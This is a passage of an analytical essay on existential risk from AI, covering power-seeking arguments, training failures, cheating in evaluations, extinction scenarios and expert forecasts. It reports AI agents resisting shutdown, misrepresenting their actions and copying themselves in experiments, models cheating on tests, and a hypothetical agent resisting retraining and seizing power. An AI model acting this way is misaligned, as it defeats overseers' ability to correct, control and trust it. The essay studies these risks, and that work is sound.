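Gallow's results depend heavily on the assumption that the values an agent assigns to different futures are independent. Such an agent could love a future with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. An agent that wants digits of π instead values every future by the number of digits it has, which more computers would increase. Instrumental convergence is much stronger for goals of that kind. Gallow also doubts that training would produce random desires, and he recommends studying what future AI systems are likely to want instead of trying to settle the matter by reasoning alone.

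*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's goals. It argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because dropping a goal is different from having one and failing to take the means to it. That may be right about rationality, but an agent that still wants to compute digits of π can foresee that retraining would lead to fewer of them, which gives it a motive to resist.

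### When power is within reach

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow that even his analysis finds biases towards keeping desires and options, though it concedes that nobody knows how large they are in practice. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a more detailed defence. He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about or make more likely, and he does not assume that the agent's values are independent.

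If one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival usually meets this condition, because an agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had died. If the better position expands the agent's options in every respect, as a large amount of money might, almost any agent will choose it and accept at least a small risk to reach it.

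Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict every trade-off an unknown agent will make. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest will rule that one out. An agent that wants only one outcome will raise its chance to 25%, since ruling out another would raise it only to 11%. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict what both agents will choose.

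This problem disappears if an agent can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Such power would help with nearly every goal, so an agent would be strongly tempted to seek it unless it was already content or the attempt would require giving up a great deal. Instrumental convergence predicts much less in a world with many strong rivals, where none can get close to absolute power. Premise (6) therefore depends on the earlier premises. The wider the capability gap, and the less people have done to limit what a system can reach, the more reason there is to expect it to try to seize power.

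Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is less convinced by the argument for takeover. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for takeover works only if the agent cares so little about such things that it would accept a catastrophe.

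He also examines the best-known mathematical result in the area, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut itself down. Each room contains several states the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state it can never leave. For any set of rewards, most ways of assigning them to the states put the best reward somewhere the agent can reach only by staying on, so agents will tend to avoid shutdown.

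Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same theorem, most agents would now choose Dreamland, because it has the most states. This implies either that developers can make AI safe by giving it enough harmless states to choose from, or that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

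This is a convincing objection to arguments that count possible rewards. It doesn't affect the π example, which depends on how one particular goal works. An agent with that goal would see that Dreamland contained no digits.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) cites experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this behaviour to giving a system a goal, tools and awareness of its situation, not to a survival instinct. The experiments show that current systems can work out the first steps of the π agent's reasoning and act on them. But researchers designed the tests to provoke such behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

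### What training puts into a model

Developers reward models for being helpful and honest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this does not ensure helpful and honest models, because a training algorithm selects for behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour during training.

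The main analogy Yudkowsky and Soares use is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave people a taste for sugar and fat rather than a simple wish for descendants, and that taste now leads them to eat ice cream. This would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the preferences of a mature AI to be just as hard to predict, and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

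Both of the mistakes that this argument requires have occurred in simple AI systems. Thorstad describes an agent whose developers rewarded the wrong thing. It earned rewards when fewer dry tomatoes were in view, and learned to put a bucket over its head. In another case the developers rewarded the right thing, opening chests with keys, but the agent also came to value the keys themselves. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

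Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute both the analogy with evolution and the evidence. The three run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They point out that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in life. A training algorithm adjusts every number in the network directly, much as learning changes the connections in a brain. They therefore think training is better compared to upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

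Barnett and colleagues also note that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, flattery and cheating on programming tasks, is distinctly human. If models have absorbed vices from human writing, they have presumably absorbed decency as well, and most of the behaviour people see in everyday use is decent. They compare suspecting a friendly model of secretly plotting against everyone to suspecting a coworker of poisoning the biscuits.

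Language models also interpret requests in context. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is probably the best objection to the π example, where most of the danger comes from the system having no other goal. A language model told to "calculate as many digits of π as you can" will normally assume that the user also cares about other things, such as keeping their computer.

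These objections make Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty hard to justify, but they do not show that good behaviour will survive a large increase in power. The agent that hoarded keys also learned by direct adjustment of its network, so fine control over a system's behaviour in training doesn't guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere. Human motives are not always safe either. Most people who would never rob a bank have never had a realistic chance to rule a country, and many people who had that chance have taken it.

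A model that gives the right answer in conversation may also fail to act on it. A researcher replying to Leahy and colleagues cited three papers from 2024 in which models that refused harmful requests in conversation carried them out when given tools. Another reader answered that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had still refused 85% of the time, and that models with better reasoning did better. On that view, the weaker models had failed to foresee the consequences, so greater capability should help. Developers' growing use of reinforcement learning may have the opposite effect, because an agent rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass them by any means that works.

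The two sides also disagree about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to take over, and that those ideas then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period. They compare the AI systems of that period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer the world. Such systems would cause problems that people could see and fix, as OpenAI has done in making each generation of its models more obedient.

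The length of the middle period depends on how fast AI capabilities rise, which premise (3) leaves uncertain. Even a long middle period would help people correct only the faults they notice. A system that behaves well because it is still too weak to gain from behaving badly would pass every test until it became strong enough to gain.

### Capability without agency

Developers would have less need to solve this problem if they could build very capable systems that pursue no goals of their own. Gallow asks why a machine could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to, just as most technology today works without wanting anything.

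In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that people could get everything they want from superintelligence through many AI services, each with a limited task, budget and time. To build a bridge, a city might use one service to propose designs, another to look for weaknesses and a third to estimate costs. The services could be superhuman at their jobs, and could even help develop better services, without any one system having a goal for what happens to the bridge.

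Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a related proposal in 2025 for what they call Scientist AI. It would explain observations and answer questions, giving a probability for each answer, but would not act. It could also supervise AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests a more general rule that developers should avoid combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He describes full AGI as this combination. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, and it does nothing until someone gives it a protein. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A highly intelligent adviser on every subject could be acceptable if it never acted on its own. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties,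 and offer developers of more limited "Tool AI" protection from that liability.

These proposals show that high capability does not logically require agency. But a capable system without agency is easy to turn into an agent. As Tarsney describes, a language model that is not much of an agent by itself becomes one when a program prompts it for a plan, carries out the plan and feeds back the results. A few hundred lines of code could do the same to a superhuman adviser. The resulting agent would probably be safer than one with hidden goals of its own, because a person would have chosen its goal and its written plans might be readable. But it would have the same reasons to get resources and avoid interruption if these helped it achieve that goal.

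The commercial incentives also favour agents, because an agent can replace an employee, while an adviser only saves the employee some time. Aguirre estimates that replacing workers could be worth a large share of the world's $100 trillion in annual economic output, and notes that companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". A firm that used only tools would have to keep paying people to act on their advice, and might lose business to competitors that didn't. The same pressure would apply to Drexler's services, since customers would pay extra for a service that coordinated all the others. Aguirre does not expect market forces alone to prevent this, so he wants governments to impose liability and limits on computing power.

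Removing agency would not remove every danger. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental problem is the raw power that superintelligence would give, whether or not any system goes rogue. A system with no goals could still help somebody design a weapon. The harmful goals would then be a person's, so this argument differs from the one in premise (6).

### Cheating as a test of conduct

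Cheating is one of the few kinds of misconduct that researchers can count. A cheating model does what earns a high score instead of what its users want. This is a small version of the gap Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Such cheating is common. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the institute's cybersecurity tests, in which five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find a hidden string of text in a simulated computer system. All five tried to cheat, using shortcuts or actions that the rules explicitly prohibited, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time. High capability therefore does not guarantee good conduct, though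 results for five models cannot show whether conduct improves or worsens as capability grows.

An agent that cheated on only 1% of its tasks would still cheat 10,000 times in a million. A tester who saw no cheating in 1,000 runs could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.3%. That would be a good record for a programming assistant, but far too weak a guarantee for a system that needed only one successful attempt to escape human control.

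Measured rates also leave out any cheating that testers miss. NIST, the US standards agency, searched records of earlier tests for cheating. It describes its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model, and warns that more capable models may be better at finding new ways to cheat. A falling rate could therefore mean that models cheat less or that testers miss more of their cheating.

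The most serious limitation is that a model gains very little by cheating on a test. In the π example, the agent behaved well until its chance of success passed a threshold, and Tarsney expects the temptation to be strongest when near-absolute power is within reach, which no current test offers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem mostly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored them, a far more limited aim than ruling people. Testers can simulate a chance to take over, but a system capable of using a real one might also recognise the simulation and behave well.

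## From loss of control to extinction, and how likely it is

A system that escaped human control and was indifferent to people would not necessarily kill them. Premise (6) links indifference directly to a serious risk of extinction, but people could also lose control temporarily, or lose it permanently and survive.

### Three outcomes

On 1 August 2012, trading software at the American firm Knight Capital began placing unintended orders. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $440 million. OpenAI's loss of control over the agents that attacked Hugging Face was also temporary. Such failures can be ruinous, and a rival bought Knight Capital the following year, but people survive to find and fix the fault.

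Lasting disempowerment is more like the position of mountain gorillas. There are now more than a thousand of them, and their numbers have grown for decades because governments protect their forests and tourists pay to see them. But they have no say in where their parks end, and they could do nothing if people stopped protecting them. Disempowered humans would likewise have no control over whether they lived well or badly.

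Extinction can happen without anyone wanting it. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century. Hunters killed them for food, farmers cleared the forests where they nested, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Leahy and colleagues fear that godlike AI would be similarly indifferent to humans.

Researchers often group disempowerment and extinction together. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Grouping these outcomes is sensible for someone deciding what to prevent, but it can make the case for extinction look stronger than it is, because much of the evidence supports only disempowerment.

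### Why a system in control might kill everyone

Loss of control is usually said to lead to extinction through competition for resources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's argument that people are made of useful resources, such as "conveniently located atoms", and need many more to survive. The atoms are a weak motive, because all the people on Earth weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than one ten-trillionth of the planet's mass.

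A system would have a much better motive for taking the resources people depend on. People need farmland, fresh water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, so a system that wanted the land for solar panels could starve them without attacking them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the most likely outcome. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AI would consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end. The prediction assumes that the AI has a goal that more resources would always help it pursue, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible.

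A system might also want to kill people to stop them from building another superintelligence, which could have different goals and become a serious competitor. But it could prevent this by destroying chip factories and monitoring data centres, which would be easier than finding and killing eight billion people. Its motive to kill people would be strongest at an intermediate stage, when it was able to attack them but they could still threaten it. An attack at that stage might fail.

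The remaining reason, side effects of industry, applies even if the system never considers people. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Using a hundred times as much power, all from nuclear reactors, would heat the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A thousand times as much would have ten times that heating effect, and people could not survive on most of the Earth's surface. Energy use would take about 350 years to increase a thousandfold at 2% growth a year, but only ten years in a machine economy that doubled its energy use every year.

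The system could avoid overheating the Earth by moving its industry into space or building more slowly, but it would need a reason to do either. Overheating might damage its equipment, but computers can tolerate conditions that would kill every crop.

### Why it might let people live

An AI system beyond human control may have to give up very little to spare people. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system that could build solar collectors throughout the solar system would lose almost no energy by leaving the planet alone.

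Yudkowsky replied to this argument in a 2024 essay that the same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that a billionaire won't send $77 to a stranger just because he can easily afford it. He is right that a sacrifice being small is not a reason to make it. But billionaires do give money to causes they care about, so a system that cared even slightly about people might make a small sacrifice for them. The sacrifice would be larger at first, when all of the system's factories were on Earth and keeping the planet habitable would slow their growth.

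Another hope is that people could trade with the system. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 1,000 reports a day or make 100 chairs, while a person can write one report or make five chairs. The system gives up ten reports for each chair it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report. Both gain if the system trades the person one report for each chair.

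This doesn't guarantee that the person can live on what he earns. If he needs six reports' worth of food a day and earns five, he starves even though both sides gain from the trade. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s but only about three million by 1960. Horses were still relatively better at some jobs than at others, but most of those jobs no longer paid for their feed. Trade also requires that the system can't just take what it wants. People could live on rent and dividends instead of wages, but only if the system respected their property.

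Some degree of care is therefore the most important of the three reasons humanity might survive. Once people have lost their power, neither trade nor the small amount of resources needed to keep them alive would protect them unless the system cared about them at least a little. If models absorb decency from human writing, as Barnett and colleagues think, preserving humanity could plausibly be one of a system's many goals. But the system would have to care about actual people, because one that valued only human conversation might keep just a few thousand of us alive, or replace us with something that conversed more.

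*If Anyone Builds It* treats survival as a remote possibility that should not distract from the main danger, and compares relying on it to drinking poison in the hope that a brilliant doctor will leave you merely paralysed. The comparison is a good argument against taking the risk, but it gives no reason to think survival is so unlikely. If AI caused extinction, people would have lost all influence over their future, so extinction cannot be more likely than disempowerment. The reasons people might survive suggest that extinction may be considerably less likely.

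### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Whether a system could kill everyone is a separate question from whether it would try to. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of the first question and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team, which also included an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of society.

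| Method | Could it cause extinction? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone, irradiate all the farmland or produce as much ash as the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs |
| Pathogens | Possibly | A combination could kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would survive unless the AI also found and killed them |
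| Greenhouse gases | Yes, in principle | A few hundred million tonnes of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide would make the whole Earth uninhabitable |

The last few survivors are a serious obstacle to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even a pathogen that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000.

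The gases would weigh less than the plastic that people produce every year, so industry could easily make them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But the report also found it unclear how AI would help bring it about. It warned that a capable attacker might combine methods, for example by firing nuclear weapons at places a pathogen had missed.

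The team concluded that, to cause human extinction, an AI would need four things: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after humans were gone. None of the scenarios could happen by accident.

That conclusion is reasonable for these three methods while people can still notice an attack and resist it, but it is less reassuring if they have already lost control of the world. A system that already ran the world's factories would not have to hide a chemical plant, and it could spend a century finding the last survivors. Waste heat from a machine economy could also kill people unintentionally. Vermeer's team also stressed that humans are numerous and widely dispersed. Passenger pigeons were too, and they went extinct, but people are much harder to exterminate because they can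 store food, build shelters and work out what is killing them.

The RAND team's method is also limited to threats that people already understand. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) points out that any path to extinction that people can describe in detail does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. But an appeal to methods nobody can imagine can't be tested, so it should not count for much by itself. The study is best read as evidence that killing everyone with known methods is difficult, even for a determined attacker.

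### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI systems can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

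The process might begin with companies replacing most of their staff. Governments would then get less tax from wages and more from the owners of AI systems, so ministers would care more about the owners' wishes than those of unemployed voters. The owners could use this influence to get rules that favoured more automation. Meanwhile, AI systems would write much of the news and advice that people used to decide how to vote. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the danger may come from interactions between several such systems, "each individually moving away from human influence and control".

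Some oil-rich states show how this could happen. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little from its citizens, and many such governments have been harsh and unaccountable. But Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has stayed one. This suggests that people could keep their influence if they built strong institutions before the money arrived. Norway still needs people to staff those institutions, though, and its police and civil servants are also voters.

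In this argument, people as a whole could end up with little influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. They would have years to notice, which is a big advantage over a sudden takeover. But noticing would not be enough, because a country that reversed course alone might fall behind others. The outcome is also further from extinction than the one in the takeover argument, because the owners, at least, might remain in charge for a long time.

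Bales describes another route that requires no takeover. He assumes that power will remain divided among many people and institutions, that change will be slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody will build AI agents with insatiable goals. In other words, he sets aside nearly everything that makes godlike AI frightening and asks whether AI could still cause an existential catastrophe. His "polycrisis" model has three parts:

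- **Harms:** AI causes several distinct kinds of damage, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents and unemployment.
- **Interaction:** together, these do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **Catastrophe:** the total is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

An engineered virus, for instance, would kill more people if disinformation turned the public against the vaccine and a cyberattack closed hospitals. The WannaCry cyberattack, which did not involve AI, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

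Bales does not claim that a polycrisis is likely. He compares his work to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without predicting that it will. He deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI, which could also interact. The AI that helped someone design a virus might help others design a vaccine within days. The last step in his model, from polycrisis to existential catastrophe, is the hardest to accept. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people at the end of a world war, and humanity recovered from both. An existential catastrophe would have to be far worse, or do some kind of damage that prevented recovery.

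### Knowledge that is dangerous in anyone's hands

Knowledge itself could do that kind of damage. Nielsen sets AI aside and imagines asking an all-knowing oracle for a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager destroy the world with $10,000 and a month's work, without arousing suspicion. He asks whether such a "recipe for ruin" exists.

Nobody knows how likely loss of control is to lead to extinction. Destroying the world might not take an enormous amount of energy, because some processes spread by themselves. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a crystal called Ice-9 is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more Ice-9, so a single piece freezes the oceans. If a crystal like that could form easily, it would probably have formed by chance already, but a fairly complicated arrangement of molecules that might never arise by chance could still be designed. Something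 a little like Ice-9 happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when bacteria that released oxygen spread and probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth.

A superintelligence could be a real version of the oracle, though far from all-knowing. Nielsen lists four things that people could hope for:

1. Recipes for ruin do not exist.
2. They exist, but a superintelligence cannot find them.
3. It can find them, but its safeguards stop people from learning them.
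4. People can learn them, but nobody is willing and able to use them.

He strongly doubts all four. Good alignment supports only the third, and it would have to work for every superintelligence anyone ever built. People have often removed the safeguards from existing models, and once the methods for building a system are known, others can build similar ones with different safeguards or none.

The fourth hope depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose a million people could follow such a recipe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that at least one would do so that year is about 63%. With a thousand people, it is 0.1%. Restricting access would greatly reduce the risk, but it would also concentrate power among those who still had access, and enforcing it might require intrusive surveillance.

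Nielsen's argument works even if premise (5) is false, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still give the recipe for ruin to someone who wanted to use it. The argument's weak point is its assumption that such a recipe exists. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, which has kept them away from most people, and future weapons may be just as hard to make. Scientists also can't safely test the assumption by looking for a recipe, because finding one would create the danger.

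### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to put a probability on the takeover argument is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He broke the argument into six steps and estimated how likely each was by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. The last column shows the overall probability if only the estimate for that row's step is changed to 0.9.

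| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Total with this step at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI agents that plan and understand their situation, at an affordable cost | 0.65 | 7.1% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use such agents | 0.80 | 5.8% |
| Agents that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 0.40 | 11.6% |
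| Some agents do seek such power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 7.1% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.40 | 11.6% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 4.9% |

Multiplying the six gives the overall estimate:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

This is about 5%. In 2022, Carlsmith added a note that he had raised it to more than 10%.

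The total depends most on the two steps at 0.40, which concern alignment and control. If the first two steps were certain, the total would still be only 9.9%, so on Carlsmith's other figures, progress in AI capability would not by itself bring the risk to 10%. But moderate disagreements over several steps can together change the total a lot. Someone who put each of the first five steps at 0.9 would get 56%.

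Carlsmith's steps are not independent. Multiplying his figures is still valid, because each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it is hard to take proper account of that assumption when estimating each figure. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, or safe, in which case each has a 10% chance. Someone who ignored the earlier steps would give each step a 50% chance, and multiplying the six would give 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because in a dangerous world all six steps would probably happen.

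In this example, the correct estimates are 50% for the first step, 82% for the second if the first happens, and 89% for the third if both happen, because each step that happens is evidence that the world is dangerous. People find it hard to revise their estimates that much in response to events they have only imagined. If Carlsmith revised his too little, his overall estimate is too low.

A related objection is that splitting any claim into many steps lowers its estimated probability. Few people like to assign 99% to a statement about the future, so they write 90%. Over ten steps, this reduces the total from 90% to 35%. Yudkowsky calls such reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". The same method can also make human survival look unlikely. If survival requires six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 26%.

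Splitting a claim into steps can also correct the opposite mistake, which is to overestimate how likely a detailed story is. People often do this because each step sounds plausible and they forget that every step has to happen. Carlsmith's six steps are therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling how worried they should be. His total also leaves out gradual disempowerment, polycrises and recipes for ruin, so it is not an estimate of all the existential risk from AI.

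### What AI researchers answer

Most other figures come from asking people directly. The usual baseline is a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of the researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean well above the median.

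Other versions of the question produced different answers. Grace and colleagues asked another group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, higher than for the same outcome from AI by any route, although one route cannot be more likely than all of them together. The groups were different people, but the gap still suggests that many respondents did not have a settled number in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites another question from the survey, on which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

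Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about the field's potential.

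For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of those who answered named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. When asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought that its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

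O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. But the two surveys are compatible, because they asked about different things. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The UCL survey is good evidence of researchers' priorities, but not of how likely they think extinction is.

Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from Grace's to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

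In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. They fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people can't. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned tended to know the least about such ideas. Knowing the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read them. Still, 78% agreed with the weaker claim that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

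### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Its latest published round on catastrophic risk, in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two possible futures. In one, progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

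| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid future is roughly what follows from premises (2) and (3). Even in that future, the median expert thought such a catastrophe probably would not happen this century. The same experts expected smaller disasters, and gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

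The figures in the table estimate the chance that a tenth of humanity dies. Extinction would be less likely, and the figures don't cover a peaceful but permanent loss of power, in which nobody need die. They are most useful for comparing the two futures. In these estimates, the catastrophe is five times as likely by 2100 if progress is rapid, and forecasters on both sides said this was because rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

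Debate doesn't necessarily lead forecasters to agree. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even though the tournament offered cash incentives for persuading others. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so part of the disagreement may reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general.

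By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on them, so their records give no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction risk.

In November 2026, Kauk put Grace's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than people's do. Loss of control was the most likely cause in 88% of the answers. The answers are not independent, because the models were trained on much of the same writing, including published surveys; 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that the models may give people the impression of a consensus that does not exist.

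### How to read the numbers

Public figures also give estimates, called "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10% to 99.9% and explains why they are hard to compare. Many have no time limit, "doom" can mean extinction or disempowerment, and each estimate depends on assumptions about how AI will develop.

Estimates of the risk are hard to compare because they refer to different outcomes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 10–25% chance that something will go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade above 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Hubinger's estimate is for a much worse event and has a deadline. "Catastrophe" also commonly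 refers to milder events. In Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe, but $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as one.

The wording of a question can affect people's estimates of extinction risk more than anything they know about the subject. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about human extinction, the median estimate was 5% with one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million with another, which asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but they also have no record of past extinctions to check their estimates against. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10–20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess",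 according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Although their estimates are guesses, many of the people who know AI best do not consider the danger negligible. That is a good reason to study it, since a 1% risk to eight billion lives is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, but it does not establish which policy is right. Vermeer thinks it "not absurd" that AI could kill everyone, but he opposes shutting down its development because people would lose the benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance, all of which would help whether the threat came from a machine or from people.

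Nielsen dislikes the idea of a probability of doom because the outcome depends on choices people have not yet made. He has heard people at AI companies quote the figure fatalistically, even though their own decisions will help determine the outcome.
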